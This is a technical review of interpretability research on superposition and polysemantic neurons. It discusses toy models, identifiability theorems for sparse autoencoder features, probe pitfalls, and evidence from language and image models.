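Each feature in the bottleneck model can have its own frequency, but in most experiments Elhage and colleagues gave all features the same one. In language, by contrast, a few words are very common and most are very rare.

When two features differ in frequency, whether they should share a dimension depends mainly on the more common one. If two independent on-off features are present with probabilities p₁ and p₂, where p₁ is larger, storing them as opposites has an expected loss of 2p₁p₂. Dropping the rarer one and always outputting zero for it has an expected loss of p₂. Sharing is therefore better if p₁ is below ½, however rare the second feature is. For example, if a feature present on 5% of inputs shares with one present on 0.01%, the expected loss is a tenth of what dropping the rarer one would cause. For a feature present on 90% of inputs, sharing with any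 other independent feature is worse than dropping the rarer of the two.

In real text, features with different frequencies can have different kinds of code in the same layer, so no single point on the phase diagram describes such a layer. Prieto and colleagues tested a network with 800 dimensions and counted a word as recovered if its score was above 0.5. A linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one. As they widened the layer, the directions of the months became nearly perpendicular, while the Roman numerals from one to ten were still arranged in order.

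Large models probably have both very rare and very common features. Elhage and colleagues note that language models store information about people who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens, the words or word fragments a model reads. The character count, by contrast, applies to every token, because every token has a position in its line. Gurnee and colleagues say that the six dimensions for the count are in constant use, which makes them less suitable for sharing with other features. They consider this an exception and warn against assuming that a subspace belongs only to the features someone has found in it.

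There is also some indirect evidence that rarity matters. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons increases from early to late layers. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this happens because later layers detect rarer things, such as floppy ears rather than edges. This fits the theory, but layers at different depths also differ in what they compute. A direct test would require estimating the frequency and importance of the features in a real model, which they list as an open problem.

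### Rebuilding features and predicting words

The bottleneck's loss sums the errors for every feature. But a language model is trained to predict the next token, so errors in its features affect the loss only if they change the prediction.

Suppose that two independent on-off features each make a comma more likely by the same amount and have no other effect. The model then needs only their sum, which it can store in one dimension. This would be a poor choice in the bottleneck, where each feature has to be reconstructed separately. When the sum is 1, the best guess is ½ for each feature, so the overall expected loss is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a given feature is on. Storing one feature and always guessing the average of the other gives the same loss.

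If e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the two features, the bottleneck's loss penalizes them by I₁e₁² + I₂e₂², where I₁ and I₂ are the features' importances. A penalty on the error in their sum is proportional to (e₁ + e₂)², which also contains the product 2e₁e₂, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. No choice of importances adds this product term to the bottleneck's loss.

In an example from Prieto and colleagues, the task itself gives the network's representations their geometry. They trained a small network to predict the direction from one American city to another, for instance that Seattle is north-west of Denver. The inputs were 1,000 separate cities, and no pair appeared more than once, so the data contained no correlations that could place neighbouring cities together. The network still learned something close to a map, and linear probes fitted on some of the cities predicted the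 coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98.

The network also used this map. Keeping only the part of the representation that encoded the coordinates reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing that part reduced it to 22%. A network trained to reproduce its input would have had 1,000 equally good features to store, but this one mainly needed two numbers. The researchers found the same pattern in a network trained on modular addition, which arranges numbers in a circle even though no numbers tend to occur together.

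To distinguish these structures from those that arise through correlations, they propose checking whether features that are close together also tend to occur together. In a language model, both causes may contribute. The months, for example, occur together in text, and a model's calculations may also require their order.

Importance in a language model also changes from one token to the next. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions for the character count, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. The count is therefore always present but rarely matters. The bottleneck's importances are fixed, so it can't represent this variation. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* raises the question of whether features are more likely to share dimensions if they are never important at the same time.

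The choice of objective can determine whether features share neurons at all. In one ReLU network, changing only the exponent of the loss caused this sharing. Predicting text could lead to more sharing than the bottleneck suggests, because many errors are harmless, or to less, because a model may need fewer separate features. Existing experiments don't establish which effect is larger.

### One layer and the best of many runs

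Elhage and colleagues showed the best of many runs both in the experiment with a ReLU on the hidden layer and in the one with the pentagons. In the pentagon experiment, training tended to get stuck in the wrong shape, so they had to train each network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss.

Tom McGrath's exact solution for two features shows that, near the boundaries of the phase diagram, training can reach the best solution from a much smaller range of starting weights than it can reach a worse one. During training, features also jumped from one fraction of a dimension to another, sometimes swapping places, and the loss dropped suddenly when they did.

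Developers usually train a large model once and keep the result. If small networks often end up with a worse arrangement, the best of many runs may be tidier than anything found in a large model. Keeping only the best run may also hide accidental polysemanticity, because it tends to discard networks in which collisions raise the loss.

The problem may, however, be less serious in larger networks. Elhage and colleagues found networks with two hidden dimensions much harder to train than those with three. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced many of the main results, so an error in the original code is unlikely.

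Two other simplifications are the use of a single layer and the lack of an activation function on the bottleneck's hidden layer. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* explains that leaving out the activation function makes the geometry easy to see, and the hope is that this doesn't affect whether superposition occurs.

In a deep network, all the later layers can help decode a layer's activations, which may allow more features to share its neurons. Shi and colleagues compare how wide a layer must be for different decoders. For a linear map to recover every combination of k active features, the layer needs a width of nearly k². For sparse optimization, which searches for the few features that best explain the activations, it needs a width of only about k, up to a logarithmic factor. With 50 active features, the linear map needs thousands of dimensions and sparse optimization needs hundreds.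 Later layers of a language model may decode better than one matrix and a ReLU, but they are unlikely to carry out a full search at every step.

Studies of large models also show that a single layer can be misleading. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, several attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, jointly build the curve for the character count because none could produce enough of it alone. In the weekday experiments, the output changed in steps when the researchers moved an early activation around the ring, but fairly smoothly when they moved one close to the output. The later layers evidently turned small differences into larger ones, an effect that a model with one hidden layer can't show.

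### What the researchers expected to generalize

Elhage and colleagues thought that real networks would probably show both superposition and a mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. They were much less sure about the geometric shapes and the way training produces them. Relaxing the model's assumptions gives results consistent with this. When features are correlated or occur with unequal frequency, the pentagons and opposite pairs break up, but many features still share dimensions.

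They tentatively placed one more result in the first group. As superposition formed, their networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small input changes chosen to make them fail. Interference is a simple explanation, since an attacker can slightly disturb one feature through each of the many others that overlap with it. But the researchers hesitated to say how much of this vulnerability in real networks comes from superposition, because there are other good explanations.

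The best evidence offered for the relevance of controlled models was that their predictions matched earlier observations of large networks, where polysemantic neurons exist and often appear in the same layer as monosemantic ones. Accidental collisions between features would also produce this pattern, so it can't show that a shortage of dimensions is the cause.

The other two observations are that polysemantic neurons become more common towards the later layers of InceptionV1, and that neurons in the first layers of language models are often extremely polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the neurons in language models may have to separate the meanings of one token, such as "die" in English and in German, each of which would be a very rare feature. The explanations for both observations rely on guesses about how rare the features are. The researchers had no statistical test for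 superposition in a trained network, and finding one is first on their list of open questions.

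## What cannot be concluded when the true features are unknown

A statistical test for superposition would have to refer to feature directions. Even the weaker claim that a neuron is polysemantic depends on a list of features, as the rotated pair of cat and car features showed.

### Mixed according to which list?

A complete record of a neuron's behaviour would show how strongly it responds to every possible input, but not which groups of inputs count as a feature. Someone has to decide that before calling the neuron polysemantic, because the term means that the inputs it responds to fall under several features rather than one.

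Suppose that a neuron fires for red circles and blue squares, but not for red squares or blue circles. If the features are colours and shapes, the neuron is mixed. But if these are cards in a game where only red circles and blue squares score a point, a network trained to keep score needs to detect which cards score, and the neuron represents only that property.

| Card | Red? | Circle? | Scores a point? |
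|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | yes | yes | yes |
| Red square | yes | no | no |
| Blue circle | no | yes | no |
| Blue square | no | no | yes |

Any two of the three properties determine the third, so logic alone doesn't favour colour and shape as the list of features. If the list is colour and score instead, the neuron for circles looks mixed, because it fires for red cards that score and blue cards that don't.

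*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* builds the list into its definition. If a sparse autoencoder has m latents with directions uᵢ, and the true features have directions vⱼ, its polysemanticity is

P = (1/m) Σᵢ (1 − maxⱼ cos²(uᵢ, vⱼ)),

where cos(uᵢ, vⱼ) is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A latent adds nothing to the sum if it points along one of the listed features. With cat at (1, 0) and car at (0, 1), a latent with direction (1, 1)/√2 adds ½, but it adds nothing if "cat plus car" is also on the list. Lengthening the list can only lower P, and if every direction were on it, P would always be zero. The measure is therefore informative only if something restricts the list. In the paper, the restriction comes from an assumed process that generates the data.

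Some mixtures, such as cats and cars, arguably look unrelated on any reasonable list of features. Since one can always add "cat or car" to a list, a property that supposedly unites the two should have to predict something new. "Scores a point" passes this test if the neuron also fires for a green triangle once the rules are changed so that green triangles score. For unit 55 of InceptionV1, the whiskers in the optimised pictures are already good evidence against a rounded outline as the property that cats and cars share.

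The pictures are weaker evidence against properties that nobody has thought of. An image classifier must distinguish cats from cars, but it could use other neurons to do so, just as a network can represent both the score and the colour of a card. The reply therefore justifies calling unit 55 polysemantic relative to the concepts people use, but it doesn't establish which features the network has. It also relies on people's ability to see what a set of examples has in common, which is unreliable.

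### Patterns in random directions

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final layer of BERT, a language model from Google. They ran sentences from four collections through the model and looked at the ten from each that most strongly activated a chosen coordinate. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described someone taking out an object. Anyone who saw only one collection would probably have given the coordinate a single clear meaning.

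The researchers then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were top examples or a random sample. The table shows how often both annotators found one:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a single coordinate | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
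| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Across the four collections, each coordinate had about 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The patterns were about as strong for coordinates (covering 6.8 of the ten sentences) as for random directions (6.9).

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of the layer. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to include a cluster of similar ones. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the same direction picks out a different cluster in each. But the researchers also found words that became steadily more or less common along a coordinate, so some of the structure was real.

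The samples are small, and the coordinates have no activation function of their own, so a random direction should do about as well as a coordinate. The result might differ for neurons. Even so, a random direction can produce either a coherent set of top examples or several unrelated sets, so a coherent set is little evidence that a direction is special, and several unrelated sets are little evidence that the network stored several features there.

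### Predicting, identifying and showing use

Researchers may claim that a feature's value can be predicted from a layer's activations, that the network stores the feature along a particular direction, or that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues treat these as separate claims that each need their own evidence.

A linear probe can predict a feature's value exactly without identifying the feature's direction. Suppose feature 1 has direction (1, 0) and value f₁, and feature 2 has direction (0.6, 0.8) and value f₂. Projecting the activations onto feature 1's direction gives f₁ + 0.6f₂, which includes interference from feature 2. A probe with weights (1, −0.75) returns f₁ exactly, although its weights point 37 degrees away from feature 1's direction. An experimenter who mistook these weights for feature 1's direction and added them to the activations would raise f₁ by 1.56 but also lower f₂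 by 0.94.

Showing that a network uses a structure in its activations requires an intervention, such as changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. The weekday experiments in language models did this, but such an experiment may show that a network uses a plane without establishing which directions within it are features.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that the training objective of sparse autoencoders rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering a particular underlying structure is a separate goal.

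### Two explanations of the same activations

Accurate reconstruction can't identify the directions, because for any invertible matrix A,

Wf = (WA)(A⁻¹f).

If a layer's activations are Wf, where the columns of W are the feature directions and f contains the feature values, then any invertible matrix A gives another description of the same activations, (WA)(A⁻¹f). The columns of WA are the new directions, and A⁻¹f contains the new feature values. There are infinitely many such descriptions. Assuming that features are sparse rules out most of them, because A⁻¹f usually has more nonzero values than f.

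But some alternatives are just as sparse. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, discuss features that occur only together with another feature. If feature 2 never occurs without feature 1, then

f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ = (f₁ + λf₂)w₁ + f₂(w₂ − λw₁)

for any λ ≥ 0. Both sides have the same number of active features, on the same inputs, and none of the values is negative.

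Suppose a network has seen only photographs of streets, in which every tree stands beside a sidewalk but some sidewalks have no trees. In set A, the sidewalk direction is (1, 0) and the tree direction is (1, 1). Setting λ = 1 gives set B, in which the sidewalk direction is still (1, 0) but the tree direction is (0, 1).

| Photograph | Neurons 1 and 2 | Sidewalk and tree values in set A | Sidewalk and tree values in set B |
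|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Sidewalk and small tree | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Sidewalk and large tree | 3, 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 2 |

Feature sets A and B both reconstruct every activation exactly. Under set A, neuron 1 is polysemantic because it responds to both sidewalks and trees, while under set B each neuron responds to one feature. More photographs of the same kind would not show which set is correct.

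A photograph of a tree in a field could show which set of features is correct. If set A is correct, the activations should be (1, 1), which requires one active feature in set A and two in set B. If set B is correct, they should be (0, 1), which requires one active feature in set B but two in set A, one of them negative. Sparsity can then distinguish between the sets, but only because the new photograph separates two features that had always occurred together.

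Without such a photograph, one could assume that the size of a tree is unrelated to the strength of the sidewalk feature. This favours set A, because in set B the sidewalk value rises with the tree value. However, the activations can't confirm the assumption. It might also help to check whether neurons in the next layer compute neuron 1 minus neuron 2, which is the sidewalk value in set A, or neuron 1 alone, which is the sidewalk value in set B. But those neurons may mix features too.

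### What identifiability results prove

Several recent theorems state conditions under which the activations determine the feature directions. Peng and colleagues assume that each activation vector is a sum of at most K out of M features, with no negative values, and that any 2K of the feature directions are far enough from being linearly dependent. They also require the inputs to include every combination of K features, with enough variation in their values. Any set of M directions that reproduces all the activations exactly under the same conditions on sparsity and linear dependence must then contain the same directions, possibly in a different order. No such set can reproduce the activations with a limit below K, and a set with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K of them on some inputs.

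The requirement to see every combination is very hard to meet. With only 100 features and five active at a time, there are about 75 million combinations. The street photographs would not meet it even if the list contained many other features, because no photograph would show a tree without a sidewalk. Peng and colleagues also point out that their theorem doesn't prove that language models have such features. One might even doubt the theorem's assumptions because its conclusion is so strong.

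A second, approximate result applies to sets with too few directions to include every feature. It requires, among other conditions, that for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. A set of m directions that reconstructs the activations nearly as well as possible then recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the total frequency of all features outside the m most common. If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only like √m, although more were recoverable in simulations. For features that occur only with a parent feature, as trees do with sidewalks here, a related theorem guarantees that one can determine when each feature is active, but not that one can recover its direction.

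*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* doesn't assume that the number of features n is known. It does require that each input contain only a small, fixed number of features, that feature directions be nearly perpendicular, and that feature values be large enough when the features are present. The strictest condition is that, for any two features, the share of one's occurrences that also include the other must be far below 1/√n. Under these conditions, the directions are approximately unique, apart from their order and length, except that another valid set may split a feature into several.

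For 256 features, 1/√n is about 6%, and in a simulation of that size a sparse autoencoder became much less successful as co-occurrence approached this level. For a million features, the limit would be 0.1%. Many related words, such as "December" and "Christmas", presumably occur together far more often than that, so the theorem is unlikely to cover a language model's whole set of features.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that without access to the true concepts, nobody can evaluate whether they have been recovered. They therefore study whether separate training runs find the same directions and assign the same values to them, which can be checked without that access. Runs that agree on the directions can still assign different values. If a sparse autoencoder had latents for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), it could explain the activations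 (2, 1) with two different pairs of latents, as 2 × (1, 0) + (0, 1) or as (1, 0) + (1, 1). Nelson and colleagues prove that for some sets of directions, any continuous way of assigning values has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs.

They also give conditions under which separate runs should nearly agree. The reconstruction must be accurate, the data must cover the activations densely, directions that are active together must be distinct enough, and the combinations must vary enough that no two features always occur together. Agreement between runs is necessary for reliably recovering the true features, but it doesn't guarantee that the recovered features are the true ones. A method that always chose set B for the street photographs would be consistent even if set A were correct.

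Shi and colleagues conclude that applying any such theorem to a real model requires evidence that its conditions hold, or a proof that violating them does little harm. A recognisable label for a latent provides neither. They also describe a proof that the directions can be recovered when researchers choose the inputs to a function and observe its outputs, whereas researchers who train a sparse autoencoder usually have only a sample of activations. The proof does not require fewer directions than dimensions, but it assumes that the function is a sum of responses to single directions.

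### What an untrained layer makes readable

A linear probe for a property may succeed because the network has learned that property or because a random layer has made it readable by chance, a possibility suggested by the toy model of pairwise ANDs.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) analyzed a layer of ReLU neurons with random weights and no biases. The inputs are on-off features, of which at most a fixed number are active at once. They proved that if the layer is wide enough, then with high probability, for any two features, some weighted sum of the neurons gives their logical AND to within a small error ε. The required number of neurons grows as 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. With a thousand features, a single random layer can make the ANDs of all 499,500 pairs readable.

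To see how this works, take the features "red" and "circle", and let the weights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Divide the neurons into those whose weights for the two features have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs. The average activations in the two groups are:

| Features present | Same sign | Opposite signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
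| Only one | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Dividing the difference by 0.47 gives the AND. Individual neurons vary widely, so the layer has to be wide. Other active features add noise but don't change the average difference when either "red" or "circle" is absent.

In the card example, "scores a point" is the sum of two ANDs (red with circle, and blue with square), so a probe can read it from a random layer never trained on the game. A successful probe for the score would therefore not show that a network had learned this property, let alone that later layers used it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that the same effect may explain why linear probes on language models can detect whether exactly one of two arbitrarily chosen concepts is present. They advise similar caution about the features that sparse autoencoders find.

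The theorem doesn't show that probes usually find unused properties. The proof uses full knowledge of the layer's weights to choose the weighted sum, and it doesn't establish how well a probe trained on limited data would do in a layer of ordinary size. It also assumes that features are sparse, and Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. Still, the result suggests using an untrained copy of the network as a control. If a probe does equally well on the untrained copy, its success is no evidence that training produced the feature. If it does better on the trained network, an intervention is still needed to show that the network uses what the probe reads.

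### Measuring polysemanticity through proxies

The definition of P above requires the true directions. These are unknown in real models, so polysemanticity must be inferred through proxies, as *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* notes. In one common proxy, a language model rates how well a written description fits the inputs that activate a latent.

The paper proposes a way to check such proxies without knowing the features. Allowing a sparse autoencoder to use more active latents, or to reconstruct less accurately, can't raise the lowest polysemanticity it can achieve, so a good proxy should tend to fall as these limits are relaxed. The paper applied this check to nine common measures, using sparse autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma model. It compared pairs in which one autoencoder did at least as well as the other on both sparsity and accuracy, and better on at least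 one. A proxy fails on a pair if it rates the better autoencoder as less polysemantic.

Random scores would fail on half the pairs. For one type of sparse autoencoder, the measure based on a language model's judgements failed on 89% of them. The best of the nine measures, which tests how well a few latents can predict a labelled property, failed on 35%.

The paper presents passing the check as necessary but not sufficient for a good proxy. Passing may not be necessary either, because the theorem concerns the least polysemantic autoencoder possible within given limits, and trained autoencoders may fall short of this optimum by different amounts. The true value of P could therefore fail the check on some pairs. A high failure rate is a reason to distrust a proxy, but it doesn't show how polysemantic the latents are. The paper suggests that better measures may need data whose meaning researchers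 control.

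## Evidence from large models

To test a toy-model prediction in a large model, researchers need an observable substitute for the unknown features. They have tried tokens, word senses, image classes and labelled properties of text.

Elhage and colleagues listed matches with earlier observations without using an explicit proxy. A neuron counted as polysemantic if the people inspecting it saw no connection between the things it responded to. Observations of polysemantic neurons had also prompted the superposition hypothesis, so matching those observations was a weak test of it.

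### Properties that a few neurons can detect

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for more than 100 labelled properties in seven open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The properties included the language of a text, a word's part of speech, the presence of a particular compound word and a person's occupation. For each property and layer, the researchers trained sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 succeeds, one neuron is enough to detect the property.

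In early layers, neurons that responded to a compound such as "social security" also responded to many unrelated word sequences, but summing the activations of a few such neurons separated the compound from other text. This resembles the code that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found in their small network, where each feature had a set of five to seven neurons that it shared with other features. Toy models that store many sparse features tend to have large weights and negative biases. This pattern was substantially stronger in the first quarter of Pythia's layers than in the rest, which hints that features share neurons more in those layers.

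In middle layers, the researchers found neurons that seemed dedicated to a broad property, such as text in French or code in Python. Removing a French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. The larger model has about half a million neurons, so others probably carry much of the same information. A neuron can therefore look monosemantic even when other neurons also represent the same feature.

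The choice of labels limits what these probes can show. A neuron that fires on every politician's name but also on other words may be polysemantic, or it may respond to a broader property, such as political content. If the comparison words are random, a neuron for people in general will look like a politician neuron, because few random words are names. Gurnee and colleagues therefore thought they could not draw firm conclusions about monosemanticity.

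The compound-word results show that early layers spread a property over several polysemantic neurons. They don't show that the layers have more features than dimensions, because perpendicular features that are rotated relative to the neurons would also be spread over several neurons each. The researchers argue that the layers have too few dimensions because there are far more possible word sequences than dimensions, but a model doesn't have to represent every sequence separately.

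Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, as expected if a shortage of neurons eases as models grow. But the change varied a lot between properties. Some gained a dedicated neuron, others split into finer properties, and many didn't change or changed without a clear pattern.

### Tokens as features

A more quantitative prediction concerns how a model's loss depends on its width. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained the ReLU bottleneck on features whose frequency falls with their rank i as 1/i^α. By changing the weight decay but not the data, they could make the network either drop most features or represent all of them with overlapping directions.

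If the network stores only the most frequent features and keeps them perpendicular, the loss comes from the features it drops. For α above 1, the total frequency of those dropped features falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the width. With α = 1.2, doubling the width would reduce the loss by only about 13%.

If the network represents every feature, the loss comes from interference, which depends on the squared overlaps between directions. In a network of width m, the squares of a unit vector's m coordinates add up to 1, so its squared overlap with an unrelated direction is 1/m on average. Doubling the width should therefore halve the loss. In the trained bottlenecks, this held for a wide range of frequency distributions, up to an α of about 1.5.

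Liu and colleagues tested this prediction on four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction to be the corresponding row of the output head, the matrix that turns a model's final activations into a score for every token. Token frequencies had an α close to 1, and the average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m.

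They then fitted the loss as C/mᵃ, where m is the model's width, plus a constant that could differ between model families and test texts. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, while the toy model predicts 1. Doubling the width therefore cuts the width-dependent part of the loss by 47%, instead of 50%. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results for another model family, Chinchilla.

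The overlaps themselves are weak evidence. More than 50,000 tokens can't all have mutually perpendicular directions in a few thousand dimensions, so some overlap at the output head is unavoidable. Random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so an untrained head would pass the same test.

The fitted exponent is more informative, but wider models are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss must come from how the layers process the text. They suggest that this part falls at a similar rate because developers roughly balance depth against width, but they didn't measure it. Other theories also predict a loss proportional to 1/m, although Liu and colleagues think these apply mainly to models with more parameters than they need. Shi and colleagues add that the analysis includes no measurements of intermediate layers.

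Even if the explanation is right, it is about directions rather than neurons. The output head reads from activations that have no activation function of their own, so the fit provides no evidence about whether the neurons in earlier layers are polysemantic.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained language models in 152 configurations at twelve sizes, from 0.3 million to 50 million parameters, varying depth and width at each size. They measured how strongly a model's outputs respond to small changes in its input and how much the responses to different changes overlap, which required no stand-in features. At each size from 10 million parameters upwards, this measure had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the loss. At 1 million and 1.6 million, the correlation was slightly negative.

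However, a low value doesn't show that a model has separated its features well. In a toy autoencoder that Sun and colleagues trained on up to 40,000 examples, the measure and the loss both fell in the later part of that range. But even with the most data, the network did slightly worse than a predictor that always outputs the average training example.

### Image classes and adversarial attacks

Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Stevinson and colleagues (2026) that looked for the same connection in image classifiers, using the classes as proxies for features.

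The theory starts with a linear model. It maps an input x to activations h = Ex and gives class i the score wᵢ · h. The most efficient way to make class b overtake class a is to move the input against the direction

Eᵀ(wₐ − w_b).

If other classes overlap with a or b, this direction can also involve their features. For example, five classes might form a pentagon in two dimensions, each with one input feature that points in the class's direction. An input that contains only a's feature, with value 1, then puts a ahead of its neighbour b by 0.69. An attacker who changes only the features of a and b needs a change of length 0.71 to close the gap, the same as if all five directions were perpendicular. If the attacker also changes the features of a's other neighbour and b's other neighbour, a change of length 0.37 is enough.

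In small synthetic models, attacks found by gradient search pointed close to the predicted direction, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Attacks designed for one network worked on another trained independently in 5% to 98% of cases, and transferred best when correlations in the input pushed both networks towards the same geometry.

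The evidence from more realistic networks is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with bottlenecks of different widths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As the bottleneck narrowed, the pattern of successful attacks correlated more strongly with the overlaps between classes in the final layer. Robustness to ordinary image corruption rose and fell with accuracy, but robustness to attacks stayed low and nearly constant, so it is hard to tell how much of the vulnerability came from the bottleneck. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability in the settings they controlled, but leave open whether it is necessary.

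Ten classes are also very few features for an image model. Two studies used sparse autoencoders to look at hidden features and reached different results. Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition. Bereska and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features from how evenly activity is spread over the autoencoder's latents, and found that this number sometimes rose with robustness. Neither measure counts true features, so the disagreement could come from the measures rather than the networks.

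### One word with two meanings

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* uses word senses as stand-ins. If a neuron responds to "plant" in sentences about factories and in sentences about flowers, it seems to combine two unrelated concepts. But the neuron may simply detect the word "plant". To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither:

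| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "The plant makes cars" and "The plant hired staff" | "The plant makes cars" and "The plant needs water" |
| Different word | "The plant makes cars" and "The factory hired staff" | "The plant makes cars" and "The dog slept" |

These sentences are illustrations. The sentences used in the study came from SemCor, a collection in which people had marked the sense of each word. It supplied 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses. The researchers ran the sentences through nine models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to LLaMA-2 with 70 billion, and recorded the activity of the neurons in each layer at the word's position. They then measured how similar the two activity patterns in each pair were.

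Pairs that shared both word and meaning were the most similar, followed by pairs that shared only the word, pairs that shared only the meaning, and pairs that shared neither. The order was the same in all nine models. It also held when the researchers compared only which neurons were active, not how active they were. In a smaller check with modern Wikipedia text, a shared word again increased similarity more than a shared meaning did, in every layer of three models.

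The paper summarizes the result as a ratio,

R = (S_word − S_meaning) / (S_both − S_neither),

where each S is the average similarity for one kind of pair. R is not itself the share of the similarity that comes from the word form. If a shared form adds F to the similarity, a shared meaning adds M, and the two effects simply add up, then R = (F − M)/(F + M). The form's share, F/(F + M), is therefore (1 + R)/2. The paper's checks found little interaction between the two effects, so this conversion should be roughly right. It gives the following shares:

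| Model | R in the first layer | Lowest R in any reported layer | Share due to word form |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.21 | 83% falling to 60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 87% falling to 65% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.91 | 0.29 | 96% falling to 64% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.91 | 0.25 | 96% falling to 63% |

For the largest LLaMA-2 model, R averaged 0.45 across layers, which corresponds to a share of about 73%. Some of this effect is present before the first layer, because a model starts with the same embedding whenever it reads the same token. In GPT-2, R was 0.71 for the embeddings and 0.74 in the first layer, so that layer added very little.

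These shares describe the similarity between whole patterns of activity and don't translate into a share of polysemantic neurons. To estimate that share, the researchers applied a standard polysemanticity score to their sentences. About 57% of the input pairs that activated a flagged neuron shared a word form. This figure applies only to text chosen for its ambiguous words, and the researchers warn against using it as a general rate.

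Correcting the score to account for neurons that detect word forms reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2 and 10.4% on average across layers. The researchers call these figures conservative lower bounds because they corrected for only the 50 best form detectors per word. The true share could be well above 10%, and the study gives no upper limit.

The form detectors, selected without using the sense labels, were neurons that responded consistently to one word and much less to others. In GPT-2, 67% of them responded about equally to both senses of their word, and only 0.1% clearly separated the two senses. Among all neurons in any GPT-2 layer, fewer than 1% clearly separated the two senses of a word.

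The researchers also tested whether the few neurons that separate senses matter to GPT-2. They removed 142 neurons at a time by replacing their activations with their averages, then measured the change in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Removing neurons selective for a word's second sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on the others. For the first sense, the increase was only 0.55, while removing random neurons lowered perplexity by 0.64 on the same sentences. The intervention is therefore good evidence that the selective neurons matter for the second sense, but weak evidence that they matter for the first.

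Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Of the latents active for ambiguous words, 18% to 36% responded about equally to both senses, and a dictionary four times as large made little difference. The paper attributes these latents to word form, but equal responses to two senses don't establish that. One of its examples is a GPT-2 latent that responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. A latent this active can hardly be detecting a particular word. It may respond to something unrelated to the word or its meaning, which would also explain the equal responses.

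The word-form explanation also doesn't rule out superposition. If word forms are the features, a neuron that detects "plant" in both senses is monosemantic, but one that also detects "church" is polysemantic. GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each layer and far more words to distinguish, so word forms could have to share neurons. A shared word can't explain why unit 55 responds to both cats and cars, because that unit is in an image model, which takes no text as input.

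### Do mixture-of-experts models share less?

Elhage and colleagues also made a prediction that went beyond their observations. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer divides its neurons into blocks called experts, and a small router selects a few experts to process each token. The others stay inactive for that token.

An ordinary layer computes every neuron for every token, even though most features are absent most of the time. Sharing a neuron among rare features uses this idle capacity. If only active neurons required computation, a model could replace a neuron shared by two rare features with two dedicated neurons. This would remove the interference and add almost no computation, because both neurons would rarely be active at once. Mixture-of-experts models partly meet this condition, since they can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. Elhage and colleagues therefore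 expected them to have less superposition.

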